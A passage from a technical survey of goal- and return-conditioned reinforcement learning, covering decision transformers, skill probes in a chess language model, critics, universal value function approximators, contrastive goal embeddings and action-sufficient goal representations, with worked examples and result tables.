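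Even without chance events, the return likelihoods describe what the recorded players went on to do, which may be far from the best they could have done. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example with two routes. The better route offers repeated rewards of 1, but the players collect each one only 10 percent of the time. The worse route offers rewards of 0.5, which they collect half the time. A return of 2 takes two successes on the better route (0.1² = 0.01) but four on the worse one (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). Apart from a factor common to both routes, that return is therefore about six times as likely on the worse route, so commanding it pushes the model toward that route. If this kind of training produces an estimate of value, it most likely estimates how the recorded players would do from the current state.

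### Models trained to predict returns

A standard decision transformer isn't trained to predict returns, and its training data contains no impossible target returns, so it isn't trained to recognize them. Several later models are also trained to predict returns.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network of 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. They put the observation before the return in each time step, so the network predicts a distribution over returns from the observation and then predicts the action from both. At run time, the system samples a return by adding a bonus for high returns to the log-probability:

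log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

The first term is the network's estimate of how plausible the return is. The second favors higher returns, with a strength that Lee and colleagues set by hand at κ = 10. The system reached 126 percent of human performance, compared with 101 percent for the recordings it was trained on, and beat a version without returns in 31 of the 41 games. These results come from a single training run.

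*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) predicts a single high return instead of a distribution. Its loss multiplies the squared error by m when the actual return is above the prediction and by 1 − m when it is below. At m = 0.5 the ideal prediction is the average return, and as m approaches 1 it approaches the highest return recorded from that history. In the first gamble, it would be 2.5 at m = 0.5 and about 8.7 at m = 0.99, and would approach 10 as m approaches 1. Reinformer then chooses its action as if a user had commanded the predicted return.

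Reinformer's own return predictions help when no recording covers a whole successful route. Suppose one recording runs from the start through a junction to a dead end and returns 0, and another runs from elsewhere through the same junction to the goal and returns 1. A decision transformer commanded to earn 0 reaches the junction and then follows the first recording to the dead end. If it is commanded to earn 1, it has a target that no recording from the start achieved. Reinformer should predict 0 at the start and 1 at the junction. On two ant-maze datasets of this kind, Reinformer's predictions gave scores 70 percent higher than a fixed command equal to the best recorded return. But the scores were only 13.2 and 10.6, compared with 78.5 and 83.5 for Implicit Q-Learning, a method that learns values.

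Zhuang and colleagues also compared predicted returns with actual ones in a kitchen task with four parts. In a run that completed all four, the prediction fell steadily as the robot finished each part. In a run that completed only two, it stayed high to the end. They take this as a sign that the model was still attempting the task. A simpler explanation is that the network predicted each return by subtracting the last reward from the previous return, without assessing the situation. The prediction would then stay the same once the rewards stopped. Subtraction can't explain a rise at a junction where the robot has earned nothing, so predictions at such junctions would be a better test.

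A third design comes from LinkedIn, which uses a decision transformer to choose whether to send a notification and in what form. Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, attach a small network to the hidden state of the return token and train it to predict quantiles of the return. A quantile is a value that the return stays below with a given probability. The paper describes the network's input as the history and current state, without the true return, so the network must forecast the return rather than copy it. An operator then commands a quantile, such as the 90th percentile, instead of a specific return. LinkedIn needed this partly because some rewards arrive too late to subtract from a target. In online tests, user sessions were 0.72 percent higher than with an agent trained by Conservative Q-Learning.

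The first gamble shows how much these designs differ. The entries below are calculations for ideally trained models, not experimental results.

| Method | Return used to choose the action | Action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer, κ = 10 | 10, in 97.5 percent of cases | Almost always risky | 1.07 |
| Reinformer, m near 1 | Close to 10 | Risky | 1 |
| Notification system, 90th percentile | 4 | Safe | 4 |
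| Notification system, 97th percentile | 10 | Risky | 1 |
| ESPER, highest label | 4 | Safe | 4 |

Knowing which returns are plausible prevents impossible commands but doesn't prevent bad gambles, because a lucky return is plausible too.

These models show that a transformer can represent an estimate of the return if its loss trains it to. They provide little evidence about a network trained only on actions. In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split Reinformer into two separate networks, one for returns and one for actions, and report that performance barely changed. This hints that the action network needed only the predicted return, not the internal features behind it.

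### Skill that a chess model infers

A network can also learn to estimate something related to the return without any training signal for it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained language models on 16 million human chess games to predict the next character of the move list. The input didn't include the players' ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating a player's strength should improve the predictions.

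Karvonen fitted linear probes to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The best probe on the 16-layer model was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. Training therefore made skill much easier to decode, although some of it could be decoded from the moves even in an untrained network.

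He then took the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average in 2,000 games by weak players, and either added the resulting skill vector to the model or subtracted it. The table gives the 16-layer model's win rate in percent against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
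| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The drops could be due to damage to the model, even though Karvonen checked that over 98 percent of its moves stayed legal. The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 percent is much harder to explain that way. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. His probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with such openings as low skill. That figure is somewhat uncertain evidence, because he fitted the probe on normal games and it had only two classes, low and high. But together with the effect of the vector, it suggests that the model can play better than it does, and that it plays worse because it estimates the players' skill as low.

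Skill differs from value, since a strong player in a lost position has high skill but a low expected return. But a decision transformer that sees earlier actions could also infer skill from them, and the formula for the ideal model shows how this inference would compete with the command. The term μ(a | s) depends on the history, so after a run of erratic moves it favors more erratic moves, while the return likelihood favors moves that fit the command. Bloom's MemoryDT kept walking toward the wrong object after a wrong turn despite a high commanded return, which is consistent with this idea. A researcher could test it by pairing high commanded returns with histories of poor play and then adding a skill vector.

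### A critic outside the policy

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measures how closely several models' achieved returns match the commanded ones, then uses a separate value network, or critic, to improve the match. For each simulated robot, the benchmark tests commanded returns at intervals of 100 and averages 30 runs at each. The gap below is the root-mean-square difference between commanded and achieved scores, averaged over nine datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert level. The total is the sum of each model's usual benchmark scores on the same datasets.

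| Model | Gap | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard decision transformer | 21.4 | 685.4 |
| QT | 34.2 | 808.6 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 812.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 856.9 |

QT and QCS are decision transformers that are also trained to choose actions a critic estimates to have high value. They score better than the standard model but match the commanded return less closely, because this training pushes them toward high-value actions even when the user asks for a low return.

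Q-ALIGN DT uses its critic differently. During training, the code runs the policy on the same states twice, once with the original returns and once with every return in the context shifted by a random amount δ. If δ is positive, the critic should rate the second action at least as highly as the first, and if δ is negative, no more highly. When the order is wrong, the loss adds a penalty:

|Q(s, a_shifted) − Q(s, a_original)|

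When the order is right, the penalty is zero. Higher commands therefore lead to actions that the critic scores higher. On HalfCheetah, where the reward is mostly forward speed, higher commands made the robot run faster.

The critic accounts for only part of the improvement. Q-ALIGN DT also has a small convolution layer that mixes neighboring time steps before attention. The table gives the gap with and without this layer, averaged over three robots.

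| Recordings | Standard | Q-ALIGN DT without convolution | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 20.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Medium | 25.3 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| Medium-expert | 18.5 | 10.7 | 6.8 |

Most of the improvement remains without the convolution. The comparison is not fully controlled, because Q-ALIGN DT also learns to predict states and the standard model's figures come from a different set of runs.

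The benchmark also conflicts with an earlier result. Tanaka and colleagues reported that their redesigned model cut the gap on HalfCheetah's medium-replay recordings to a quarter of the standard model's. In the benchmark, the redesigned model has a gap of 50.2 on those recordings, and the standard model has a gap of 30.9. The choice of targets may explain part of this difference. Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the range of recorded returns, whereas the benchmark sets its range by robot, so it probably includes targets that the weaker recordings never reach. A model that accurately reproduces those recordings would miss such targets.

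### Whether the need for a critic shows that value is missing

A critic changes what the training rewards, which could help a decision transformer whether or not the network already had its own estimate of value. The need for a critic therefore does not show that the estimate is missing. A network can represent information without using it, and imitation does little to train a decision transformer to use an estimate of value. Even if the network represented both expected values in the first gamble perfectly, the loss would still train it to take the risky action when the commanded return is 10.

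In a single-state experiment by Lin and colleagues, the reward for an action a is 1 − a², so the best action is 0, but the recordings include only actions more than 0.5 away from it. A critic trained on these recordings estimated the missing rewards well enough to guide other models to actions that the recordings lacked. The decision transformer did not find these actions, even when a predicted return replaced the commanded one. Lin and colleagues conclude that finding such actions requires a Q-function. This is a reasonable account of the behavior, but it does not show what the decision transformer represents, because a model that represented the whole reward curve but imitated the recorded actions would fail in the same way.

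A standard model may still not hold the same estimate as a critic. A critic of this kind learns from single steps, so it can combine the first half of one recording with the second half of another and value a route that no player completed. The return labels cover only whole recorded episodes. Q-ALIGN DT's critic also learns from the actions that the policy chooses at raised returns, and alignment got worse when the critic stayed fixed after its initial training. A decision transformer could most easily learn how well past players did, but the estimate that helps therefore includes more than that.

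Probing for value in a decision transformer trained only to predict actions would address the question directly. None of the studies above does this, though other work may. The usual controls would be to pair each state with many commanded returns and to compare the probe with one fitted to the raw state.

A researcher could use states like the first gamble, but with odds for the risky action that depend on the state in some complicated way. The risky action's expected value would then vary while the ideal action at each command stayed the same, so the network wouldn't need the expected value for imitation. If a linear probe recovered it anyway, the researcher could lower that estimate in the activations while keeping the command at 10. An ideal imitator would still take the risk, so a switch to the safe action would be evidence that the network's own estimate can override the command.

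## Goals as vectors in value functions and contrastive learning

Goal-conditioned agents often also have a critic, a value function V(s, g) whose estimate depends on the goal. A common design maps the state and the goal to separate vectors and combines them with a simple operation such as a dot product, so the goal affects the estimate only through its vector, the goal embedding. If such an agent reaches distant goals without computing the steps in between, training must have encoded in the vectors some of what a planner would compute.

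### A table of states and goals

A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a single network that estimates values for every combination of state and goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, picture these values as a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Training a separate value function for each goal would learn the table one column at a time. They learn it as a whole, in two stages:

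1. Factorize the table. An algorithm finds a short vector for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row vector and a column vector comes close to the value in their shared cell.
2. Train two networks. One learns to output the row vector from a description of the state, and the other learns to output the column vector from a description of the goal.

The first stage uses only the numbers in the table, not what the states look like. It can fill in a missing cell, because the rest of the row and column determine the two vectors, but it can't produce a vector for a goal that has no column. In the second stage, the goal network can produce a vector for any goal whose description it is given as input. On a small grid world, learning in two stages was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values.

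### A corridor with four squares

In a simple example, an agent can move left or right along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount of 0.9. The value of a goal d steps away is therefore 0.9^d. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses a more general form of this relation to turn values into distances.

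The exact table has rank 4, so dot products can reproduce it perfectly only if each vector has four numbers. The best approximation with two numbers uses these vectors, which serve for both states and goals because the table is symmetric:

- square 1: (0.915, 0.362)
- square 2: (0.962, 0.155)
- square 3: (0.962, −0.155)
- square 4: (0.915, −0.362)

For state 3 and goal 4, the dot product is 0.962 × 0.915 + 0.155 × 0.362 = 0.94, and the exact value is 0.90. The table gives the exact values, with the approximations in parentheses.

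| State | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.97) | 0.90 (0.94) | 0.81 (0.82) | 0.73 (0.71) |
| 2 | 0.90 (0.94) | 1 (0.95) | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.81 (0.82) |
| 3 | 0.81 (0.82) | 0.90 (0.90) | 1 (0.95) | 0.90 (0.94) |
| 4 | 0.73 (0.71) | 0.81 (0.82) | 0.90 (0.94) | 1 (0.97) |

Suppose the agent is at square 2 and its goal is square 4. Square 1, to the left, has a value of 0.71, and square 3, to the right, has a value of 0.94, so the agent moves right. The approximate values are off by up to 0.05, but they give the correct move for every state and goal.

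The second number in each vector represents how far left or right the square is. Without it, the values for goal 4 would be 0.84, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.84, and those for goal 1 would be the same, so the agent would head for the middle of the corridor whatever its goal.

The information a goal vector must contain also depends on how the network combines it with the state vector. In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues replaced the dot product with γ^‖a − b‖, the discount factor raised to the distance between the two vectors. This formula reproduces the corridor's table exactly from a single number per square, its position.

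To choose a move with this table, the agent has to look one step ahead, using the fact that moving right from square 2 leads to square 3. A table of Q-values, which has a row for each pair of state and action, removes the need for this lookahead.

### Goals that the network has not seen

Schaul and colleagues found the same gap between values and behavior in a maze of four rooms. As they lengthened the vectors, the agent's behavior soon stopped improving, but the errors in the values kept shrinking. When each vector had three numbers, one seemed to separate the corners of rooms from their interiors, and the other two together seemed to identify the room.

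They then tested the networks on new goals in Lava World, a grid with deadly blocks. They trained on a random half of the possible goals, using vectors of seven numbers, and the networks produced usable values for the other half. A list of memorized behaviors with one entry per training goal would have no entries for those untrained goals.

In a harder test, the training goals were in three of the four rooms and the test goals were in the fourth. The agent scored about 24 on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and optimal behavior scores 100. Even this score depended on training that had already included the fourth room's squares as states. It also depended on the state and goal networks sharing features, which made what one had learned about a square available to the other.

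In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Schaul and colleagues treated eating each pellet as a separate goal and trained 150 value functions, one per pellet. They fitted a UVFA to 29 of these and compared its predictions for five other pellets with the values learned directly. The predicted and learned value maps look alike, but the comparison was visual, with no numerical score.

These results show that a network given a state and a goal vector can generalize to new goals, at least those similar to the goals in training. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, attribute this kind of generalization to the network's ability to interpolate. That fits the low score in the fourth room, where the network had to extrapolate.

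### Learning the vectors by comparison

A UVFA needs values to learn from. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains the vectors without values or rewards, by training two networks to tell real futures from random ones. One network turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible goal into a vector ψ(g). The dot product of the two vectors is the score for whether the goal is a real future of that state and action.

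For a positive pair, the training code takes a state and action from a recorded trajectory and a later state from the same trajectory, which is another use of hindsight relabeling. It draws the delay at random, with short delays more likely than long ones. At a discount of 0.9, it picks the next state 10 percent of the time, the one after that 9 percent, the third 8.1 percent, and so on. For a negative pair, it combines the state and action with a state drawn at random from the data.

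Training maximizes

log σ(φ(s, a)·ψ(g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(φ(s, a)·ψ(g⁻)))

where g⁺ comes from the positive pair, g⁻ comes from the negative pair, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The objective rewards high scores for real futures and low scores for random ones.

To find the ideal score f for a particular s, a and g, write p(g | s, a) for how often g appears as a positive after s and a, and p(g) for how often it appears as a negative. The score's contribution to the objective is

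p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g))

and solving for f gives

f = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The ideal score is therefore the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that g follows this state and action, p(g | s, a), divided by the overall probability of g. Eysenbach and colleagues show that p(g | s, a) is a Q-value for an agent whose reward at each step is proportional to the probability of being at g on the next step.

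Suppose the corridor recordings come from an agent that moves left or right at random. Every square is then equally common, so p(g) is 0.25 for each. The table gives the ideal scores when the agent is at square 2.

| Goal | p(g) after left | p(g) after right | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.397 | 0.187 | 0.46 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.321 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.153 | 0.263 | −0.49 | 0.05 |

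The higher score points the right way for each goal, even though the recorded agent had no goal.

### When the highest score is the wrong action

The formula for the ideal score depends on the loss. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried InfoNCE, a popular loss that gives the network one real future and many random ones and trains it to pick out the real one. Only the differences between the candidates' scores matter for this choice, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The ideal score becomes

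f = log [ p(g | s, a) / (p(g) c(s, a)) ]

where c can be any positive function of the state and action. In the corridor, training could add 1 to every score for moving left from square 2 at no cost to the loss. For goal 4, left would then score 0.51 and right 0.05, and the agent would go the wrong way. Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this with an extra penalty that pushes c toward 1.

InfoNCE can also work in the other direction, comparing one future with many candidate state-action pairs. The free term then depends only on the goal, so it adds the same amount to every action's score and doesn't change their ranking.

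Both losses also use a p(g | s, a) that averages over all the goals the recorded agent was pursuing, and there are usually many. Suppose a door leads toward g, but the recorded agent usually went through it and then turned toward another goal. Going through the door will score low, even though an agent heading for g would not turn away. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that training still approximately improves the policy if it discards trajectories that would have been much more or less likely had the agent been pursuing the goal it actually reached. In practice this filter could hurt performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

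### Acting without simulating a step

The agent chooses the action with the highest score for its goal g. Because p(g) is the same for every action, this action also makes g most likely. At square 2 with goal 4, the agent compares 0.05 with −0.49 and moves right. It has to cross square 3, but the calculation contains no record of that square for a researcher to delete. When there are too many actions to compare, Eysenbach and colleagues train a policy network to output high-scoring actions, and this network can then run without the critic.

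The critic uses one network to compute φ from the state and action, and another to compute ψ from the goal. Neither network can search for a route from the state to the goal, because neither receives both, and the dot product that combines their outputs is too simple to do so. The critic therefore meets the third claim by design, because it combines the target with the state but does not compute the steps between them. Its information about the future is a summary of past trajectories. This argument doesn't apply to the policy network, which receives the state and the goal together.

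Eysenbach and colleagues also probed the vectors φ(s, a) from an agent trained on images of a nine-room maze. A linear probe predicted the length of the shortest path around the walls to the goal with less error than a probe on a standard hindsight-replay agent or on an untrained image network. Minimizing the loss should produce roughly this result, because for a fixed goal the score is a linear function of φ(s, a), and if the chance of reaching the goal shrinks by a constant factor with each step, the score falls linearly with distance.

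The method did well on a benchmark where a simulated four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from recordings alone. The contrastive version in the table adds an imitation term to the policy's loss and trains five critics.

| Maze | Decision transformer | Imitation with a goal input | Contrastive | Implicit Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.6 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 87.5 |
| Medium, "play" data | 1.0 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
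| Large, "play" data | 0.0 | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large, "diverse" data | 0.2 | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

On the larger mazes, the imitation model, which receives a goal instead of a return, already has most of the advantage over the decision transformer. The contrastive score adds another 14 to 17 points.

Later work has used much deeper networks in contrastive agents. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) compares the usual 4 layers with up to 64 and reports that the deeper networks perform 2 to 5 times better on robotic manipulation, over 20 times better in long mazes and over 50 times better with simulated humanoids. These gains could come from better vectors, a better policy network or more stable training, and performance alone doesn't show which. Running the path-length probe on networks of different depths would show whether the vectors improve with depth.

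### Waypoints between two vectors

A planner also produces intermediate states, which a score does not provide. *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a planner can calculate these states directly from the start and goal vectors.

They use a single network ψ for all states and a learned matrix M, so that Mψ(s) acts as a prediction of the vectors that will follow s. The score is −½‖Mψ(s) − ψ(g)‖², which is higher the closer g lies to the prediction. They make two assumptions:

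1. Across the data, the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with the same variance c in every direction.
2. The exponential of the score equals p(g | s) / (p(g) C), where C is a constant.

Given a start s and a goal g, the vector of a state on the way is then also Gaussian, with mean

Σ (Mψ(s) + Mᵀψ(g)), where Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c+1)) MᵀM + ((c+1)/c) I

The first term in the brackets predicts forward from the start, and the second predicts backward from the goal. If M is the identity and c is large, the mean is the midpoint between the start and goal vectors, and a sequence of waypoints is evenly spaced on the line between them. A smaller c pulls the waypoint toward zero. The start and the goal each get a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5 at c = 1, and about 0.01 at c = 0.01.

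The paper leaves open whether a sufficiently expressive network can always satisfy both assumptions, but a short calculation shows that it can't satisfy them exactly. From any starting state, the probabilities of all future states must sum to 1. If the vectors are Gaussian and C is constant, this requires Mψ(s) to have the same length for every s. Gaussian vectors vary in length, so this is impossible unless M is zero, in which case the current state gives no information about future states. The waypoint formula still holds if C varies with the starting state, because its derivation needs only the shape of the distribution. However, the paper's loss reaches its optimum where C is constant, so vectors that fit the formula perfectly would not minimize the loss.

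A more practical difficulty arises when there are two routes to the goal. The ten open squares of the maze used earlier form a ring around two walls, with A and J on opposite sides. If training arranges the squares' vectors in a circle, as would be natural for a ring, the midpoint between A and J is the center of the circle, where there is no square and all ten are equally close. A single Gaussian can't represent a choice between going round the top and going round the bottom.

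The method still worked in the test maze. A simple controller steered straight toward its target, which is enough for nearby goals but not for distant ones. It reached the hardest goals 18 percent of the time on its own and 84 percent of the time when it followed a series of waypoints calculated from the vectors. Waypoints from another method, which trains its vectors to encode distances in time, did not help. Vectors can therefore encode distances even if the points between them are not useful as waypoints. On recordings of a robot hand opening a door, with 39 measurements per state, the interpolated waypoints were also closer to the real intermediate states than the waypoints from alternative methods.

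Following waypoints is planning, but the researchers' code computes the waypoints and the network only supplies the vectors. In this experiment, the vectors reduced planning to a few matrix operations but did not replace it. The improvement from 18 to 84 percent doesn't show that contrastive policies need waypoints, because the comparison was with a controller that doesn't account for walls.

### How an agent with a single goal explores

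The clearest evidence that goal vectors affect behavior comes from an algorithm that gives a contrastive agent one difficult goal from the start, with no rewards and no easier goals to practice on. The agent explores effectively even though it never succeeds at first. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this exploration to the similarity between each state's vector and the goal's, ψ(s)·ψ(g).

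Their argument starts from the assumption that training aligns φ(s, a) with the average vector of the states that follow. Taking the dot product with the goal vector gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = average of ψ(s_future)·ψ(g)

An agent that maximizes the score therefore also maximizes the goal similarity of the states it will pass through, so similarity acts as a reward that nobody designed. The equation can hold only up to a scale factor, because the algorithm gives every vector a length of 1 and the average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1. If this factor were positive and constant, it would not change which action is best.

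Before training, all states have nearly the same vector as the goal, so they all look promising. Every state that the agent visits without finding the goal then loses similarity to it, and the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. This happens because the loss trains the network to tell visited states apart, and a component that they all share doesn't help with this. Since each vector has a fixed length, training shrinks the shared component to make room for differences. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity falls to zero in a simplified setting where the goal vector stays fixed. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal itself appears in positive pairs, and similarity rises along the successful path. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this rise in experiments but could not prove that it always happens.

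They first tested the account on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three locations without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To exclude effects specific to neural networks, they stored each state's vector in a table and updated it directly, and they gave the agent the rules for which state follows each move. The states that the agent visited most had lower similarity to the goal before the first success and higher similarity afterward.

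They then replaced the vectors with a table of similarities, one number for each pair of states, and trained it with the same loss. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples. With three disks, the puzzle has 27 states, so the table has 729 separate entries, and updating one doesn't change the others. By contrast, changing a state's vector changes its similarity to every other state. The exploration therefore depends on the shared vectors, not just the loss, and it doesn't require a neural network.

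Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent an imaginary goal in a four-room maze, using a random vector that didn't correspond to any state. The vectors of the visited rooms moved away from the goal vector in the order the agent explored them, until they were at right angles to it. Another agent, which collected its data by pursuing goals from all over the maze, did not show this drop in similarity for frequently visited states, and it explored poorly.

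Three further experiments, in mazes with continuous movement and neural networks, tested whether similarity drives behavior:

- They moved the agent's starting point close to the goal partway through training. It went to the nearest region with high similarity, even when a shorter path led to the goal.
- They gave a patch of one room the goal's own vector. The agent visited that room much more often and made detours to the patch even on runs in which it reached the real goal.
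- They gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room both during training and afterward, and found other routes to the goal.

The detours resemble goal misgeneralization. They also show that similarity encodes more than a copy of the instruction, because it can indicate the wrong location for the goal. The last two experiments are stronger evidence than the Tower of Hanoi correlations because they are causal interventions whose results the theory predicted.

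However, these interventions act through training. Changing the vectors changes the scores that the policy network learns from. The results show that the geometry of the vectors shapes what the policy learns, but they don't show whether a trained policy uses that geometry when it receives a new goal.

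## What a goal vector keeps and what the policy uses

A policy network can use only the goal information that the encoder put into the goal vector. In the four-square corridor, an agent at square 2 has the same value, 0.90, whether its goal is square 1 or square 3, but it has to move left to reach square 1 and right to reach square 3. A vector that keeps only enough information to predict the value can therefore be useless for choosing a move.

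### Enough for the value, enough for the action

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, define this difference exactly. Write S for the current state, G for the goal, A for the optimal action, V for the optimal value and Z for the goal vector, which the encoder may compute from the state as well as the goal. The vector is value-sufficient if

Δ_V = I(V; G | S, Z) = 0

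and action-sufficient if

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here, I denotes conditional mutual information. In the second formula, it measures how much the full goal would reduce uncertainty about the optimal action once the state and the vector are known. If Δ_A is above zero, no amount of training makes the policy optimal. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the policy's average divergence from the optimal policy is the sum of a modeling error, which training can reduce, and Δ_A, which depends only on the encoder.

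Their simplest example is an agent on the integer line that moves by +1 or −1 and pays 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The optimal value depends only on the distance:

V(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

With a discount γ of 0.9, a goal three steps to the left or right has a value of −2.71. The table compares three possible goal vectors, assuming that left and right goals are equally likely.

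| What the vector contains | Δ_V | Δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| The difference, s − g | 0 | 0 |
| The distance between s and g | 0 | 1 bit |
| The sign of s − g | Above 0 | 0 |

The distance gives the exact value, but the policy can't use it alone to choose a direction because it has to act before it sees the next vector. The distance would be enough if the agent could try each move and see whether the distance fell. The policy can choose the right move from the sign, which doesn't determine the value.

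The distance vector is possible only because the encoder sees the state. *DAGR* (2026) describes a more common design in which the encoder sees only the goal, so the policy gets the same vector in every state. To encode distance, that vector must give the correct distance from every state. A goal at distance 3 from 0 could be at 3 or −3, but if it is also at distance 2 from 1, it must be at 3. Hyeon and colleagues prove more generally that if the value is zero only at the goal itself, a goal-only vector that gives the exact value from every state must be different for every goal, and is therefore action-sufficient. A vector can preserve the values without being action-sufficient when the encoder sees the state, or when the vector reproduces the values only approximately.

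Hyeon and colleagues also measured both gaps in a task where an agent on a 4 × 4 grid carries one of two cubes to a target square. The task has only 4,352 states, so they could compute the gaps exactly.

| What the vector keeps | Δ_V | Δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Directions only | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances only | 0 | 0.08 |
| The value only | 0 | 0.23 |

They generated 2,000 more encodings at random and found that success depended much more on Δ_A than on Δ_V. The design of the test partly explains this result. The agent took the average of the optimal actions over all goals that share a vector, rather than using a trained policy, so it could fail only because of missing information. The experiment still shows that the two gaps can diverge in a task with more structure than a line.

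### A robot arm with perfect subgoals

Hyeon and colleagues tested whether training on values discards information about actions. They used HIQL, a method with two policy networks. The high-level policy proposes a subgoal 25 steps ahead, and the low-level policy chooses the actions to reach it. An encoder trained as part of the value function compresses the state and the subgoal into ten numbers, which both policies use.

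Poor performance could come from bad subgoals, so one experiment, in which a simulated robot arm moved cubes, replaced the high-level policy with an oracle that supplied states from an optimal trajectory. Given these subgoals, the low-level policy still succeeded much less often with the value-trained encoder than with an encoder trained together with the policy.

Hyeon and colleagues argue that the value function was not at fault, because its estimates reliably rose along optimal trajectories. This check only tests whether the estimates order states correctly on the optimal path, but training also uses values for states off that path. Still, the better policy also learned from value estimates, which determined how strongly it imitated each recorded action, so the estimates were at least good enough for that.

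The repair is to train the encoder on the low-level policy's own loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded action. If the recordings are optimal, then

Δ_A ≤ loss − H(A | S, G)

where H(A | S, G) is the randomness in the optimal action itself, the lowest loss any policy can reach. A policy can't come close to this minimum if its goal vector lacks information that the action depends on. The table gives success rates in percent for the full two-level system.

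| Task | Encoder trained on values | Encoder trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Mixed objects | 56 | 78 |
| Cubes, from images | 5 | 53 |
| Mixed objects, from images | 23 | 53 |

Action sufficiency alone does not explain these scores. Passing the raw subgoal to the low-level policy loses no information, yet it scored only 27 on two cubes and 23 on three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the low scores to the high-level policy having to predict every irrelevant detail of the subgoal. The oracle test is better evidence about the effect of lost information because it removes this prediction problem. A single-level method, GCIQL, scored 69 on two cubes, so the two-level design is not always the best choice.

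An encoder trained on Q-values scored 42 and 32 on two and three cubes, close to the scores of the encoder trained on actions. This makes sense because Q-values rank the actions, so a vector that preserves the Q-values also preserves which action is best. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2018) describes an older method that also starts from actions. It places two goals close together if a trained policy takes similar actions to reach them.

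### A goal as its distance from everywhere

Park and colleagues propose a goal vector that ought to contain everything a policy needs. A dual goal representation describes a goal by its distance from every state:

φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …]

where d is the smallest number of steps if the environment is deterministic. In the ten-square maze used earlier, the vector for goal D is:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
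|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Breadth-first search would assign these labels to the squares. An agent at A can compare B's 2 with E's 4 and move right. It would be following a reactive rule, because whoever computed the vector has already done the search.

Park and colleagues prove that this vector contains enough information for an optimal policy. The policy in their proof picks the action whose next state is closest to the goal or, if outcomes are random, the action with the highest expected discounted value. This requires knowing where each action leads. The theorem doesn't show that a network trained on the vector will learn to extract the information it needs.

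Park and colleagues also prove that the vector ignores noise. If two camera images show the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, each state is equally far from both images, so they get the same vector. This is compatible with Hyeon and colleagues' proof that a goal-only vector has to distinguish every goal, because the two proofs define success differently. Hyeon and colleagues assume that only the exact goal state counts, while Park and colleagues accept any observation of the same underlying situation.

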